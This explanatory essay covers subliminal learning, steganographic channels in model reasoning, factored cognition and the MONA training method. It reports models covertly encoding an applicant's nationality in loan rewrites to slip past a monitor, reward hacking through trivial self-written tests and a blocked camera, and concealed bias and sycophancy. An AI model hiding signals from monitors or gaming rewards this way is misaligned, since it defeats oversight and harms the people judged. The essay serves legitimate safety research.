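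There is evidence against a private code. Reasoning that Llama wrote for math problems also helped other models, including GPT-2, predict the answers, and GPT-2 is probably too weak to decipher anything elaborate. So the text contains useful ordinary language, but it could also contain hidden information. Rewording the text is not guaranteed to remove that information. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that how much a text conveys depends on who reads it.

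The text can also transmit a bias without any secret code. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, Claude gave plausible reasons for opposite decisions on the same résumé and never mentioned race or gender. Someone who saw only the written reasoning would reach the same two decisions, so hiding the résumé at the last step would not have removed the bias.

### Subliminal learning

A model's training data is also a channel, and a wide one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment:

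1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any response containing anything except numbers and separators.
3. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining responses. It never sees the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and 100 responses to each.

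The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training. The filter removes every word, but it doesn't make the channel narrow. A response of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 responses can carry about a million bits.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the two begin with identical weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. To a good approximation, the teacher's outputs change by JΔ, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes a small training step to imitate those outputs, minimizing squared error, its own weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

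Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any topic therefore never moves the student away from it overall, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument fails. The calculation doesn't identify which traits come along, and it is only a rough guide when, as here, the teacher differs from the student by a prompt instead of by its weights.

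### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues found this transmission fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose *rank* sets how complex it can be. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Restricting how much the student can change is not a dependable defense, since the effect was strong at rank 32 but disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

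The effect also depended on the prompt. When the student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt but answered without one, the rank-32 figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

In later work, the teacher only judges text that the student wrote. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write up to five number lists per prompt. A judge, running on the same model with a prompt about loving an animal, picked its most and least favorite lists. Training the student on those choices strengthened its preference for the judge's animal, and training it on the reversed choices weakened that preference. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weak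 for pandas. A second round sometimes strengthened it.

The judge could send up to about 4.3 bits with each choice, because there are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst list from five. That is more than the one bit per sample that Magistrali and colleagues describe. Over the 30,000 pairs they allowed for this kind of training, the judge could send at most about 130,000 bits, while identifying a favorite among five animals takes only about 2.3.

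In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the same thing with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored the text. The researchers compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They found a reliable shift toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of text and animals. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the shift disappeared.

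The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in most cases the student's choices barely changed. But Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judges came from the other model family, which fits the idea that the models must be related. But using an unrelated teacher or judge may not be safe. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a teacher with a hidden preference selected examples from an existing set of human-style preference data, and the trait transferred to different student models. The same work could often recover a prompt that named the hidden trait, so developers may be able to detect some of these signals. They may have to look for more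 than one trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together.

Lampson's masking rule suggests a stronger protection for some tasks. If a program scores math answers against a fixed key, the score depends only on the answer and the key, so there is no judge whose preferences could affect it. For tasks without a key, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive, developers still need a judge with some freedom in how it scores, and it could use that freedom to pass hidden information through the scores.

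## Does splitting a task among workers with limited information prevent misbehavior?

When a task needs a judge, a designer can still limit what the judge sees. *Factored cognition* divides a task among several workers (people or AI models) so that each judges a small part without seeing the rest.

The nonprofit Ought studied the idea as a way to build AI systems whose reasoning people can check. Ought's *Factored Cognition* begins with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can hand parts of it to 100 fast copies of yourself, who each get 15 minutes too. If every copy can call on 100 more, you have 10,100 helpers after two rounds, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes.

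In a 2018 talk, Ought described how such a system could work. Each worker opens a workspace containing one question, and can answer it, take notes or ask subquestions. Other workers answer the subquestions in fresh workspaces. A workspace receives only its question and the answers to its subquestions, though these can include a pointer to something long, such as a book. Each workspace goes to a different person for a short time, so no worker can build up unrecorded knowledge of the whole task.

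### What the separation guarantees

A worker's answer can't depend on information the worker didn't receive. As with the masked résumé, the design guarantees this, but the guarantee fails if the worker can get the missing information another way, such as through a search tool or shared memory.

But another worker usually wrote the question. If that worker saw an applicant's name, the question may depend on the name, and the answer may too.

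The combined output can also reveal things that no single worker knew. One worker might report that the only employee in a company's Leeds office filed a complaint, and another might report that Ana Ruiz is the only employee there. Whoever combines the two reports can tell that Ruiz filed the complaint, though neither worker could.

### A résumé and three workers

Suppose a company splits résumé screening among three models. The extractor reads the whole résumé and rates five skills from 0 to 4 on a fixed form. The scorer sees only the form and a job description, not the applicant's name or college, and gives each skill up to 8 points. The combiner sees only the five scores, adds them up and recommends an interview if the total is at least 30.

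The scorer never sees the applicant's name, but the extractor does and can react to it. The extractor has to decide, for instance, whether "helped move a database to a new system" deserves a 3 or a 2 for database skills. Suppose the scorer gives two points for each level of a rating. An applicant with five 3s gets 30 points and an interview. If the extractor lowers one rating to 2 because of her name, she gets 28 points and no interview. The scorer and the combiner have both worked correctly, and neither could have detected the problem. The form can be filled in 5⁵, or 3,125, ways, which is more than enough to encode a one-bit fact such as the applicant's group.

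The company could mask the name and college before the extractor reads the résumé. If the masking works, the recommendation would not depend on either field, but neither would the score from a single model that read the masked résumé. The split still helps because a hobby or writing style that serves as a proxy can reach the scorer only through the ratings. The extractor is also easier to test, because an auditor can change the name on a résumé and compare two short forms.

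Some of the judgment has moved to the people who designed the form. If they include a skill that mostly one group has had the chance to learn, the scorer will reward it. The combiner has no discretion if it only adds up the scores, but if the company trains it on past hiring decisions, it may learn to give that skill extra weight.

### Splitting questions for a language model

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether separate contexts make a model less easily swayed. They used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

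In their factored method, the model first breaks a question into subquestions. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed. The model then answers each subquestion in a new context that doesn't contain the original question. Here the answers were 1996 and 2004. Finally, the model sees the original question again, along with the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

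The researchers then added a remark to each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy without the remark | Drop with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions answered in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
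| Subquestions answered in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

The benefit seems to have come from answering the subquestions in separate contexts, since breaking the question into parts didn't help by itself. When the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context, the user's remark did more damage than it did to ordinary reasoning.

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points when nobody was misleading the model, perhaps partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. But with the misleading remark, accuracy was about 73% with separate contexts and about 65% with ordinary reasoning. The remark still had some effect, probably because the model could see it both when writing the subquestions and when choosing the final answer.

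The final answer also depended more on the written steps. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the answer changed 33.6% of the time with separate contexts and 9.6% of the time with ordinary reasoning. Separate contexts had no clear advantage in another test, where the researchers made A the right answer in every worked example to see whether the model would start favoring A. This barely affected any of the methods that reason before answering.

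These results come from one model that predates today's reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. Newer models can still be swayed when they reason in a single context, and they may not mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. However, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that a user's influence remained detectable even in very short reasoning. These findings may be compatible, since a reader can sometimes spot the effect of a hint that the model never mentions.

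*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. In the large majority of cases, a model gave in to the user in both its reasoning and its answer, or in neither. The rates of giving in differed between reasoning and answers by only 1.39 percentage points on average after one message, and by 0.77 points under repeated pressure. This suggests that a design should shield both the reasoning and the final answer from the user's opinion, as separate contexts do. Single-context tests can't show how much this would help a current model.

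### When training undoes the separation

In a 2022 essay, Ought also addressed how developers should train the workers. It contrasted training on outcomes, which rewards a system for its final results, with *process supervision*, which judges each step by whether it is the right thing to do. A search engine trained on outcomes learns from users' ratings of its results. With process supervision, developers might split the question of whether a page is trustworthy into parts, such as whether its author is an expert, and train a component for each.

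Process supervision includes no proof that a component will learn only its assigned role, though the essay calls it "safety by construction". Ought itself had said in its 2018 talk that building a system from steps people endorse was far from a guarantee of good behavior.

Judging every step may also fail if the reward for the final result still reaches the earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a loan task much like the résumé pipeline. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers invented the applications so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

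With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality in its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it cited these figures as evidence of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same finances, it wrote that they left "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never flagged the rewrites, but the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply.

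The deciding step never saw the original application, so the contexts really were separate. Training had given the two steps a shared code.

### Limiting what a reward can reach

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …,

where r_i is the reward for step i and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, the monitor catches nothing, and the reward for the deciding step is the share of correct decisions. An honest rewrite then leads to a total reward of 0 + 0.7, and a coded one to 0 + 1. Training therefore reinforces the code.

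Farquhar and colleagues' alternative is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It chooses each action to maximize

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to judge in advance, without seeing what the action leads to. In the loan task, the monitor's verdict served as the approval. Honest and coded rewrites both earn 0, so the rewriting step has no reason to develop a code. The model trained this way made about as many correct decisions as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

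Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later steps. In their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximizing. Ordinary training creates such a path from the rewrite, through the decision, to the reward for accuracy. MONA leaves that reward out of the rewriting step's objective, which removes the path.

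The theorem applies to *multi-step reward hacking*, where earning the undeserved reward takes at least two steps. Two other experiments tested this. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning a reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and bad programs. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by tests the model hadn't written.

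The other experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Using the original study's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

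### What MONA leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent misbehavior that is rewarded within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could still flatter a user if flattery were rewarded immediately. If a rewritten loan application contained a clue to the applicant's nationality, the deciding step could still learn to use it, because that step would be rewarded immediately for accuracy.

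Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA doesn't guarantee a model will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes a reason to learn them, but a model might have learned them elsewhere, or might find a first step that is rewarded for some other reason.

Splitting the task can still fail to prevent misbehavior if the approval depends on the outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each rewrite to a frozen copy of the deciding model and used the resulting reward as the approval. The rewriting model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen copy's decisions. The researchers warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed such a code would correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on the forecast would reward the code without knowing it was there.

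An overseer who judges actions only by foresight will also miss good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could learn such a move, and in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a learned one, which is closer to what a real developer would have. No agent learned to cheat in these pilot runs, but even the best version did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so most agents had barely learned to do anything. They may not have had time to learn to cheat.

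### Tasks that resist splitting

Some work may be impossible to do well in small, isolated pieces. Ought's 2018 talk gives the example of a problem halfway through a math textbook. A reader who reaches it has spent weeks learning the concepts needed to solve it, and nobody can teach them all to someone who has only 15 minutes.

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. Experts read a movie review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

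The system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the passing score and the method of combining judgments after seeing the results. Two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%.

Some false arguments passed because each step looked reasonable. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations from a review that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were adults, but the clues were scattered, and no short quotation could show this.

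A programming experiment in 2018 had similar trouble. Volunteers worked on math puzzles for ten minutes each, then handed their notes and code to the next person. The 103 participants started 40 puzzles and solved four. A one-line bug remained through a chain of 41 people. This was a weak test of factored cognition, since many puzzles had only a few participants and everyone could see the whole problem. It mainly shows how much time people lose catching up on someone else's work.

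Critics see the same difficulty in ordinary companies, where people who work on different parts of a product have to keep talking to one another. For example, the cheapest way to fix a blurry camera lens may be to change the software, which neither a lens specialist nor a programmer would discover alone. Defenders reply that AI workers can be copies of one model, with no rival careers to protect, and that developers could design an elaborate system of cooperation once and reuse it everywhere. But someone still has to design that system, and a single essential subproblem that nobody can split may be enough to make it fail.

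This objection matters most for anyone who hopes to build a general-purpose AI from isolated workers. A company that wants to keep names out of its hiring decisions needs to split only one task, and it can check how much accuracy it loses.

### Who sees the whole task?

The model that splits the task usually sees all of it, so it can still misbehave. In hiring, a biased model could ask workers about one applicant's strengths and another's weaknesses, and every worker could answer honestly and still contribute to an unfair decision. The designer can prevent this by writing the questions in advance and using the same ones for every applicant, much as some secure agents fix their plan before reading untrusted text. However, the system then can't adapt its questions to an unusual résumé.

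Harmless parts can also add up to a harmful whole. A stalker could ask one worker when a running club meets, a second which park a photo shows, and a third which of the park's exits are unlit. Each request looks ordinary to the worker who receives it. A reviewer who saw all three might refuse, but adding that reviewer gives up some of the separation. In hiring, for example, a reviewer who sees the full résumé and can block a decision could discriminate based on the applicant's name.

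Even a well-designed split may not last, because developers can often improve a system's measured performance by training all its parts together. Ought warns in its essay that this soon destroys the meaning of the parts. Its example is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the game. MuZero's developers trained all the components together to win, so that component doesn't have to represent the game in a way people would recognize. Ought also acknowledges that systems trained as a whole have already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

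Separate parts might sometimes be cheaper. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Ought's essay gives the example of a robot arm. A developer could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose movement network. The second option may be cheaper because many robots can share the same two networks. But if the developer then fine-tunes both networks together for a particular arm, the networks can develop a private code, as the two steps did in the loan experiment.
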